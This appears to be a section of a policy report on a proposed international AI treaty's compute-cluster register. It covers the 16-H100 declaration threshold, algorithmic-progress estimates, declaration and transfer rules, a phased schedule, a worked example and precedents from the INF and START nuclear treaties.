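The contributions also affect who has influence. Under the November agreement, a small state would join for free, but the two governments that pay for the CTB would also adopt its budget and appoint its head. The ISIA's budget would go before a conference in which every party has one vote. Pooling would cost far more than either body. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about five gigawatts of power, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

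### The objection to a two-member council

An obvious objection to the November agreement is that two governments would set limits on AI for everyone. Guterres told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" (UN India, 2026). He was speaking about AI in general, but his remark applies closely to an Executive Council with two members. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

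Scher and colleagues reply that their Council reflects existing power. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in these two countries, so a limit that either rejected would have little effect. Their proposal would let the Council add states with particular leverage over AI, and would leave its final membership to the negotiators. Guterres agrees that power is concentrated. He said in November that the capacity to turn AI into weapons lies with two countries and a few companies, and called this extremely dangerous.

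The reply shows that the United States and China have to consent, but it is less convincing as a reason for keeping everyone else off the Council. Scher and colleagues estimate that without enforcement elsewhere, a pact between the two countries would probably last only a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The two would also need cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which control much of the supply of chips, memory and chipmaking machines.

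Taiwan's position is especially delicate because China claims the island. Taiwan already admits IAEA inspectors through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, although it is not a party to the NPT, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. The CTB would then give China whatever information Taiwan declared.

An agency more like the IAEA would still leave the United States and China with some privileges. If it referred violations to the Security Council, either country could veto a response, as could Britain, France or Russia. Under the ISIA's majority rule, though, none of them could stop an inspection alone.

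### The UN call of November 2026

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked UN member states to start discussing a common framework for managing AI's risks. He wants them to develop it within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world.

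The elements he listed include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, but not chips, clusters or training limits. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the next day he told the Security Council that countries should also agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks. An evaluator can test a finished model without knowing how many chips a country has, so a framework could include everything he asked for without a registry.

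Guterres has come closer to arguing for a registry when speaking about pauses. In September, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quoted him warning that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem. A government that wanted to verify another country's pause would need to know where its large clusters were. A duty to declare them would fit most naturally under the "basic transparency requirements" in his framework.

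Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of GPUs that would give poorer countries a basic level of computing power, and Guterres has proposed a global fund to build their capacity. Shared pools could help the designers of a registry, because they are easy to list and access to them would give small states a reason to join. In a video message, President Macron of France suggested a tougher incentive, which was to make access to markets depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security that 18 heads of state and government had signed. Trager and colleagues would enforce their certificates in a similar way.

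Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the one-year deadline. The nuclear precedent took much longer. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but the NPT, which gave it many of its inspection duties, did not enter into force until 1970.

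## The size at which a cluster must be declared

A duty to declare "large" clusters means little until the treaty specifies a size, which determines how many sites governments must report and how much computing a violator can leave undeclared without breaking the declaration rule. The MIRI draft has the most precise definition so far.

### The definition in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues define a covered cluster as one with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. This means more than 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations a second (TFLOP/s) or more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of memory, counting only the memory attached to the AI chips.

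Chips count as one cluster if any of three conditions holds:

- they are in the same place;
- the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total;
- someone has networked them to work on a job together, at whatever speed.

Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits a second, so two people with a few chips each do not form a cluster just because both are online. Chips in the same place count as a cluster even if no cable connects them, which would include boxed chips in a dealer's warehouse.

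The draft also expresses the limit in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. One H100 scores 15,824 (989 × 16), and 16 of them score 253,184. The score is about the same in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, which removes most of the ambiguity about precision.

The earlier treaty text, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets a threshold only for computing capacity. Scher and colleagues added the memory threshold to prevent people from secretly spreading a training run over many chips. Memory limits how large a model a group of chips can hold, and slow chips can have plenty of it. For example, 24 older chips, each with a third of an H100's speed and the same 80 GB of memory, have a capacity of only eight H100-equivalents, so the earlier text would exempt them. The later text would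 cover them because they have 1,920 GB of memory in total.

### How long an undeclared cluster would need

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, defines a compute threshold as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Negotiators can express it in FLOP or FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues use FLOP for training limits and FLOP/s for clusters. The two units are related by the time a training run would take.

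They assume 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is about twice as fast as in 16-bit, and half of peak speed. Sixteen chips then perform 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, useful operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP, above which a training run needs approval, in 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The 10²⁴ ceiling is a hundred times as far away, so it would take two years. The same calculation gives these times for larger clusters:

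| H100s | 10²² FLOP (approval needed above this) | 10²³ FLOP (limit on further training of existing models) | 10²⁴ FLOP (ceiling for new models) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a run like Grok 4's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 1.6 years |

In 16-bit arithmetic every one of these times would double. Either way, a treaty that kept the 10²⁴ ceiling but required declarations only above 1,000 chips would let an undeclared cluster break the ceiling within a month. The calculation also works in reverse and gives the largest cluster a treaty can leave off the register:

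cluster threshold = training limit ÷ (useful FLOP/s per chip × longest time a hidden run could last)

If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and a run could be kept secret for two years, the threshold is 16 chips. Negotiators who thought that nobody could keep a run secret for more than six months could raise the threshold to 64.

The declaration threshold is less effective at preventing violations that start from models that existed before the agreement. A violator who downloaded a strong open model could exceed the limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training in 73 days, using a cluster too small to require declaration.

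Splitting a run over several small clusters is another way to evade the threshold. Four groups of 16 chips in four cities could in principle do in six months what would take one group two years. They would count as one covered cluster because their owner had networked them to work together on a job. But an accuser would have to show what the chips were doing, not just that they were there.

### The definition applied to particular clusters

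H100s usually come in servers of eight. Two such servers in one room have exactly 16 chips and 1,280 GB of memory, and the owner would not have to declare them because the definition uses the words "greater than". The owner would have to declare them after adding one more chip, or after replacing the chips with a model of the same speed and more memory.

Three servers in the same building, with 24 chips in total, are one of the draft's examples of a covered cluster. They are covered even if three separate tenants own them. Running together, they could reach the ceiling in 16 months.

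The list of examples also includes the GB200 NVL72, which Nvidia sells as a single rack of 72 chips. If each chip is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, like the processors at Colossus 2, the rack has a capacity of about 180 H100-equivalents, 11 times the limit. It could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two months. The other examples are a pod of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and every supercomputer.

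A university laboratory with one or two eight-chip servers would be exempt if it were the only occupant of its building. Many laboratories share a building, though, and their servers would be counted together. Whether servers in different buildings were counted together would depend on the speed of the campus network. If a laboratory lost its exemption, the draft would allow the owners of its chips to move them to a declared facility and keep using them remotely.

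Someone who plays computer games at home would not cross the limit. A top gaming card of 2025 has 32 GB of memory, so it would take 41 of them in one place to pass 1,280 GB. An internet café or games arena could have that many. Whether its owner would have to declare them depends on whether gaming cards count as AI chips. The draft's definition covers chips designed mainly for AI and "may" include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose, with the details left to an annex. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves consumer graphics chips out of its analysis and recommends further research on whether they could produce violations.

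### Why 16

Scher and colleagues' first reason for the figure is that it fits the training limits. They also think that anything someone can train on 16 chips in a realistic time probably poses little risk, if the ban on research holds. The figure also places almost no burden on hobbyists, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many.

The price keeps individuals from breaking the rule by accident, but it would not deter a company or a government. The price is also falling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the same capacity would cost about $230,000 after three years.

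Small clusters are much harder to find than large ones, which favors a higher threshold. Scher and colleagues expect even a threshold of 16 to be challenging to enforce, and they chose it partly because lower ones would be less and less feasible. But they say it might have to come down to eight, the size of a single server. Sixteen is a compromise between what they think would be safe and what they think inspectors could enforce.

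Scher and colleagues set the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP slightly below the scale of good models in mid-2025. They put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its successor DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. The largest training runs far exceed the ceiling. Grok 4's was about 500 times as large, and the post *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates, based on Anthropic's total computing power, that Claude Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ FLOP, or 1,000 times the ceiling. The gap is widening, since the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

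Anyone who wants only to prevent runs larger than today's can therefore choose a much higher threshold. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP and have American companies register runs above 10²⁵ with a US regulator. With a ceiling of 10²⁷ and the same two-year allowance, the formula gives a cluster threshold of 16,000 H100s. Governments would have far fewer sites to declare, and laboratories and most small companies would never be inspected. But developers could keep building models as large as today's largest. Scher and colleagues reject that because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

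### Algorithmic progress

The fit between 16 chips and 10²⁴ FLOP holds only for the algorithms of 2025. If the computation needed to train a model of the same ability falls by two-thirds each year, the threshold would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and about two after two years to give the same protection. The ceiling would also have to fall, to about 10²³ FLOP after two years. This is the main objection to any fixed number, and it is stronger the faster algorithms improve.

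The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the computation needed to reach a given performance in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, but it also takes this from a 2024 study, so it adds little independent support.

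*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the threefold figure with a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of threefold by Gundlach and colleagues. The Gundlach estimate is weaker support for the figure because it measures the falling price of running models, not the cost of training them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a higher rate for modern models, about sixfold.

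Estimates that include post-training, the later phase in which developers refine a model's skills, are even higher. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, puts the rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold. He calls the evidence shoddy. Developers often do not publish their compute use, and one of his own papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. A critic showed that correcting this assumption might make the rate as much as nine times slower.

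Scher has also abandoned the threefold figure. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he examined models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, he fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, to estimate how fast the minimum was falling. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, he estimated 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

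Scher measured catch-up, the speed at which later developers can match an existing model with less compute. This matters for a registry because it determines when a small hidden cluster can reproduce what once took a large one. As a check, he compared two models in Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen2.5-72B took roughly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need about 16 years to train the older model and 19 months to train the newer one.

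When Scher posted the analysis on LessWrong, a reader objected that the results ranged too widely to trust, from almost no improvement at one level to a factor of more than 19,000 at another. The reader also said that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and that recent models "think" for longer before answering, which replaces some training compute with inference. Scher agreed that tuning to benchmarks was an important limitation, but suggested that longer thinking might count as algorithmic progress. The reader also thought that threefold was too low, and forecast a fall of nearly 13-fold over the following year for one level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made a direct comparison of the same kind and found a median of about tenfold, but describes the method as quite unreliable.

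The rates lead to very different thresholds:

| Fall in compute needed per year | Whose estimate | Threshold equal to 16 H100s after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's and Scher's ranges | 8 | 4 |
| 3-fold | Figure used in the MIRI draft | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 6-fold | Cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 10-fold | Ho, best guess | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 20-fold | Scher, best guess | 0.8 | 0.04 |

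At Scher's rate, a treaty that began with a limit of 16 chips would have to cover single chips within a year. A limit that began at 16,000 chips would still be about 1,800 after two years if it were divided by three each year, but only 40 if it were divided by 20.

Small clusters may benefit less from new algorithms than these rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the measured gains came from a few changes that help large runs more than small ones. As Ho describes the experiments, replacing an older type of network with a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern continues, a ceiling on training would also limit what new algorithms can contribute. But this offers little reassurance about the 16-chip threshold, because the researchers put the total gain at roughly 3,360-fold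 for runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in ten days. They extrapolated that figure from much smaller experiments.

### Restricting research to keep the threshold fixed

Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" and relies on regular reviews to lower the limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that lowering limits can work for long, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they would restrict research into training AI with less compute.

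The restriction would have to be very effective. Even if it slowed algorithmic progress to 1.3-fold a year, eight chips could do the work of today's 16 in under three years. The training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves some margin for leaks. If progress were threefold a year, it would be nearly six years before a run at the ceiling could match Grok 4, which used 500 times as much compute. At Scher's rate of 20-fold a year, it would be about two years.

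There is some evidence that stopping large training runs would by itself greatly slow progress at the frontier. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), the training compute of the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, far more than the estimated gains from algorithms that all developers share. A limit on compute would remove the larger of these two sources of progress. It would slow progress in small models less, because their developers gain more from better techniques.

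Better data is harder to restrict than better algorithms. Ho thinks most recent gains came from data, including text that existing models generate to train new ones. In an early example, DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the ability of a larger one and used about 3% as much training compute. The MIRI draft leaves existing models in use, so a violator could use them to produce training data. Inspectors could stop this in approved runs, where only listed techniques are allowed, but runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.

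Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue despite the ban. They propose that the CTB test models trained in the supervised band between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to learn what a given amount of computation can now produce, and adjust the thresholds accordingly. These tests would reveal gradual progress, but might give little warning of a sudden advance or of an approach outside deep learning that needs far less computation.

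Delay makes all of this harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that improving algorithms is mostly ordinary research and engineering, which AI may take over relatively early. Programming shows signs of this. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged code requiring very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This finding covers only coding, and progress in training methods may not speed up as much.

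Scher and colleagues would rather leave consumer hardware alone, but another proposal would regulate it if production grew enough. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes Plan A, under which governments would act if production of consumer chips seemed likely to reach about twice its 2026 level. They could cap the number of chips and issue permits that companies could trade, or require manufacturers to redesign gaming chips so that nobody could use them to train AI. Manufacturers could sell the redesigned chips without limit, and buyers would not have to declare them.

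## What a declaration contains and how it is kept up to date

When a cluster exceeds the threshold, its government must describe it in enough detail for other states to check. Article V of the agreement by Scher and colleagues sets out the register's contents and deadlines, and the chip movements that a state must announce between updates.

### What goes into the register

The first register is due within 120 days after the agreement enters into force, and updates are due at least every 90 days after that. The register lists the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and their interconnects (the network links between them).

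If an entry gives a cluster's location and number of chips, inspectors can compare it with the building and its power supply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates a site's peak power by multiplying the rated power of its chips by 2.03, to allow for other computing equipment, and then by about 1.1 for cooling and power conversion. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 12,000 of them need about 19 MW. If the site had a 60 MW connection, the operator would have to explain what the remaining capacity was for.

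The type of chip determines how many H100-equivalents each chip counts as. A government that listed 10,000 of Colossus 2's newer processors as H100s would conceal about 15,000 H100-equivalents, even though its chip count was correct. The interconnects show how many of the chips can work together on one training run. If a state declared two halls as separate clusters and inspectors found a fast link between them, the state would have understated the size of the run it could carry out.

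Serial numbers allow inspectors to follow individual chips. Inspectors can pick a few chips from the list and ask to see them, or look for numbers that appear at two sites or that no manufacturer issued. Without serial numbers, a state could send 1,000 chips to a secret site and leave the declared total unchanged, and only a full count would reveal the gap.

A serial number on a label is weak evidence by itself. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators set up non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment they had already shipped. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using serial numbers for a first check, then switching the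 chip on and verifying its identity with the cryptographic key built into it.

The words "where available" leave another gap, since a government could say it has no serial numbers for chips it does not want to discuss, such as smuggled ones. If China listed the serial numbers of chips that Nvidia had sold to a buyer in Malaysia, it would give the United States evidence about the smuggling route.

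### Transfers and broken chips

A register goes out of date when chips move, so transfers of AI chips need 14 days' notice and the CTB's approval. Inspectors may watch the move and ask for records of who held the chips at each stage. If the chips cross a border, the sending and receiving states must both agree on the route and the handover with the CTB. In an emergency, a state may move chips first and report the move as soon as practicable.

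These rules make it harder to move chips ahead of inspectors so that they are counted at two sites, or to make a shipment disappear in transit. They are stricter than the equivalent rules for nuclear material because chip owners would need permission before a move. Under a US regulation reprinted by FindLaw, a company that transfers material under IAEA safeguards must report the transfer by the end of the next working day, and the recipient has ten days to report its arrival.

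Broken and surplus chips stay on the register until the CTB certifies their destruction. Owners may not salvage or sell parts from them without permission, because a repairer could combine parts from several broken servers into a working one. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, which would give owners a reason to hand them in.

### Moving clusters into declared facilities

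Consolidating chips in declared facilities is meant to make them easier to inspect. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each facility within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. It also says states should try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, so that inspectors can more easily tell what the chips are doing. The draft acknowledges that many data centres mix the two and that separating them may not be worth the effort.

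Owners would keep their chips. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could normally stay where it is, once inspectors had added cameras, seals and other security. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into larger facilities, where their owners could still use them remotely. The draft has no general rule for clusters between these sizes, so whether they moved would presumably depend on how well inspectors could secure the site. Governments could offer cheap electricity to owners who moved early, or buy their chips. States would not be allowed to break up a cluster to bring it below the threshold.

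States would have to finish consolidating within the same 120 days, which looks difficult. Governments can find large data centres within days or weeks, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some may have to build more space before they can take in chips from elsewhere. Consolidation also makes a country's chips easier for other states to disable, which the drafters consider an advantage because it would deter a government from breaking the agreement.

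### The phased schedule

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues propose dealing with the largest clusters first, because these could break the training limit soonest and are the easiest to find. By day 1, authorities should have identified every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents and begun monitoring it, with staff at the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. They would reach clusters above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest by year 2. To meet the first two dates, governments would have to locate their larger clusters, train inspectors and obtain equipment before the agreement entered into force.

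This schedule would register most chips long before most clusters. The drafters assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a pattern with many small items and a few enormous ones, which they fitted to the data in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If the smallest covered cluster has 16 chips and the exponent *a* is greater than 1, the formulas are:

share of clusters larger than *x* = (16 ÷ *x*)^*a*

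share of chips in those clusters = (16 ÷ *x*)^(*a* − 1)

An exponent of 1.1, chosen only as an illustration, gives these results:

| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring | Share of all covered clusters | Share of their chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 0.08% | 53% |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 1% | 66% |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 13% | 83% |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 100% | 100% |

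The outcome depends heavily on the fitted curve's exponent. At 1.5, clusters above 10,000 would hold only 4% of the chips, and authorities would have reached 40% by day 100. The data on small clusters are also thin. The dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity and includes only systems with at least 1% of the computing power of the leading one at the time. In March 2025 that minimum was about 2,000 H100-equivalents, so the number of recent clusters near the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is an extrapolation. The general conclusion is more certain than the fitted curve because a handful of companies own most of the world's capacity.

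The schedule also conflicts with Article V, which gives states 120 days to register and consolidate every covered cluster. A state that took until year 2 to do this for its smallest clusters would be in breach for about 20 months. The appendix partly resolves this conflict, since owners are expected to report all covered clusters by day 100 and the remaining time is for finding unreported ones. A final text could set separate deadlines for reporting a cluster and for completing the search.

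In their commentary on Article V, the drafters mention a slower alternative that allows ten days for clusters above 100,000 and another 30 for those above 10,000. They warn that any phased approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

### A worked example

Varland is an invented state with five covered clusters, all made up of H100s in servers of eight. On day 90 it submits its first register:

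| Site | H100s | Serial numbers | Interconnects | Deadline in the phased schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data centre | 12,000 | All listed | One network, 400 gigabits a second per chip | Day 1 |
| Cloud company | 2,400 | All listed | Two halls with a slow link between them | Day 10 |
| Weather institute | 320 | All listed | One network, 200 gigabits a second per chip | Day 100 |
| Software start-up | 48 | Missing for 24 second-hand chips | 100 gigabits a second per server | Year 2 |
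| University laboratory | 24 | All listed | Servers not networked | Year 2 |
| **Total** | **14,792** | | | |

The commercial data centre is one of five clusters but has 81% of the chips. Together, it and the cloud company have 97%.

The university's cluster is too small to stay where it is. On day 90 Varland tells the CTB it wants to move the 24 chips to the commercial data centre. The CTB approves, and on day 104 inspectors watch the servers leave one building and arrive at the other. The institute and the start-up move their chips there before day 120. Varland's next register, due by day 180, therefore lists two sites, with 12,392 and 2,400 chips. The total is still 14,792, and every serial number from the first register should reappear.

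Inspectors then compare the register with sales records from manufacturers, server makers and dealers:

| | H100s |
|---|---|
| Sold to buyers in Varland | 15,320 |
| Less: resold abroad, with export papers | −120 |
| Less: held by owners with 16 or fewer | −152 |
| Should be in the register | 15,048 |
| Declared | 14,792 |
| **Unexplained** | **256** |

There may be an innocent explanation, such as an owner throwing away broken servers before the agreement or a dealer reselling some abroad without keeping the papers. But the gap, though only 1.7% of the expected total, is large enough to matter, because 256 H100s would reach the training ceiling in about 46 days on the drafters' assumptions about speed. Inspectors can use the serial numbers to identify which 32 servers are missing and who bought them, so they can start with the buyer instead of searching the whole country. The IAEA's *Nuclear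 Material Accounting Handbook* has a comparable category, "material unaccounted for".

Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors might see only samples of the sales data. If inspectors chose 100 of the 1,915 servers sold in Varland at random and tried to trace each one, they would have a roughly 80% chance of picking at least one of the 32 missing servers.

This kind of comparison requires the companies' own records. The public figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* come from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. They are good enough to estimate the world's total, but not to find 32 servers. Avellar and Grunewald point out that US export records show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site now, so inspectors would still have to account for everything that had left or broken since.

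### Whether 90 days is often enough

The world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it grows by about 31% every 90 days, so nearly a quarter of the capacity in each register would be new since the previous one. Any cluster of more than about 130 H100s could also reach the 10²⁴ ceiling between two updates. Transfer notices and the tracking of new chips from the factory therefore have to reveal a new cluster before it has run for long, and the updates serve mainly as a periodic check on them.

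A large operator should be able to produce a list every 90 days, since it already needs an inventory to run the site. The United States already requires inventory logs and six-monthly reports from foreign data centres approved to receive chips under its "Validated End User" programme. Article V would double that frequency and extend the duty to far smaller owners, some of whom may keep their inventory only in a spreadsheet.

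Individual transfers could be a greater burden, because Article V sets no minimum size for them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate Colossus 2, with about 440,000 processors, would replace roughly 2,000 a year, or five a day. Its operator could not give 14 days' notice of a failure, so it would probably keep declared spares on site and store broken chips to send away in batches. The CTB could also give standing approval for routine repairs. The draft already includes a presumption of approval for sales between parties, so most requests should be a formality.

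New chip models also arrive quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Nvidia's B300 chip brought in most of the company's AI revenue by January 2026, while the H100's share had fallen below 10%. The CTB would need an agreed conversion figure for each new model before states could declare it consistently. It would also have to deal with old chips. If chips last five years on average, about four million of the roughly 20 million shipped by the end of 2025 would need certified destruction each year.

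An agreement might slow the turnover of chips, because developers would need fewer new ones if they could not train larger models. The Executive Council could also cap annual production at a level that allowed for replacements and modest growth.

Belfield proposes a registry of individual chips in which producers and resellers would log every transfer from fabrication to destruction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a database that would also record each chip's past owners and declared use. Such a registry would have no 90-day gap, but it would depend on every seller reporting honestly. According to the University of Cambridge, researchers behind a similar plan warned that it could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips". A hidden cluster of ghost chips would still breach the MIRI draft if it exceeded the threshold.

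## Data exchanges under the INF and START treaties

Rival powers have already exchanged lists like Varland's for nuclear missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Two Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, START I (1991) and New START (2010), limited the long-range missiles and bombers that each side kept. Under all three, each government told the other which of these weapons it had and where, and let inspectors check. Scher and colleagues cite these treaties as precedents for their register of clusters.

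### The INF list and its inspections

The INF list is a memorandum that the two governments signed with the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Some Could Become Museum Pieces* gives its length as about 140 pages, compared with 56 for the treaty and its protocols. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) calls the memorandum an integral part of the treaty, so the data had the same legal standing as the ban.

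The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987) first gives the totals for each country. The United States had 689 intermediate-range and 178 shorter-range missiles, and the Soviet Union had 826 intermediate-range and 926 shorter-range missiles. The memorandum then lists each base. For Greenham Common in England, it gives the latitude and longitude to the nearest second of arc (about 30 metres on the ground), 101 missiles, 29 launchers and seven training canisters. For Postavy, now in Belarus, it gives nine missiles and nine launchers. A diagram of each base showed its boundaries. None of this was secret, and a footnote gives a State Department telephone number for people who wanted the diagrams.

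The first figures exchanged under the INF Treaty were as of 1 November 1987. Each side updated them soon after the treaty took effect in June 1988 and then every six months, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. Between updates, a government had to give 30 days' notice before destroying missiles and report the destruction within 48 hours. It also had to report moves between sites within 48 hours of completing them. The MIRI draft is stricter because it requires notice and approval before chips are moved.

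Inspectors checked the whole list in 60 days, from 1 July to 29 August 1988. An official history of the American inspection agency, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, records 114 American inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and 31 Soviet inspections. The teams recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other listed items. One team from each country also measured a sample of the other country's missiles and launchers, so that later inspectors could use a tape measure to tell a banned missile from a permitted one. Richter writes that the results generally confirmed the declarations.

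After the first 90 days, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year, falling to 15 and later ten. These followed a fixed sequence:

1. The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team was coming, without naming the site.
2. The team named the site between four and 24 hours after it landed.
3. Within an hour, the host had to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site.
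4. The host had nine hours to get the team there.
5. The team had 24 hours to search any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold a listed item.

The team then wrote a factual report, and only governments could judge whether the other side had broken the treaty. By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. American inspectors had made more than 400 visits, and Soviet inspectors had made 230.

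The Soviet Union covered 22 million square kilometres, too much to search, but it had declared about 130 sites under the INF Treaty, and a team could inspect one in a day. The treaty allowed the missiles only at declared sites or in transit between them. If an American satellite photographed an SS-20, the main Soviet missile under the ban, anywhere else, the picture would be evidence of a violation, even if the United States did not know how many SS-20s existed in total. After the three years allowed for destruction, having even one missile anywhere would be a violation, because Article IV, as reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *INF Treaty Text*, says that no such missiles "shall be possessed by either Party".

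Short-notice inspections covered only the sites on the list. A government that suspected an undeclared site had to rely on satellites and spies. The MIRI draft would add challenge inspections.

### START I and New START

START I allowed each side to keep 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Because these weapons stayed in service, the two governments were more careful with the details. A memorandum listed the numbers and technical data, and each side updated it every six months. They exchanged exact coordinates and site diagrams under a separate agreement, which Scher and colleagues describe as classified. A treaty on compute clusters could split its register in the same way, publishing national totals and restricting access to addresses.

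Scher and colleagues also borrow from START I, which prohibited states from placing intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites, where an observer could confuse them with civilian rockets. The draft's provision on separating AI chips from other computers has the same purpose.

START I also covered missile performance, which inspectors could not determine by counting missiles. During a test flight, a missile transmits telemetry, which is data such as its acceleration, to engineers on the ground. With some exceptions, the treaty prohibited the two sides from encrypting telemetry and required them to hand over recordings after each test. Analysts could use the recordings to work out how much weight a missile could carry and how many warheads it released. The nearest equivalent for a compute cluster would be a log of the computations its chips had performed.

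New START took effect in February 2011. The two sides had to exchange their first data within 45 days and updated the database every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Slides from the U.S. State Department list 43 types of notification, covering events such as movements, flight tests and new types of weapon. Each missile and bomber also had a permanent, unique identifier, whereas START I had required identifiers only for mobile intercontinental missiles. With these identifiers, the two sides could follow a particular missile from a base to a repair plant and back, and inspectors could check the code on a missile against the database.

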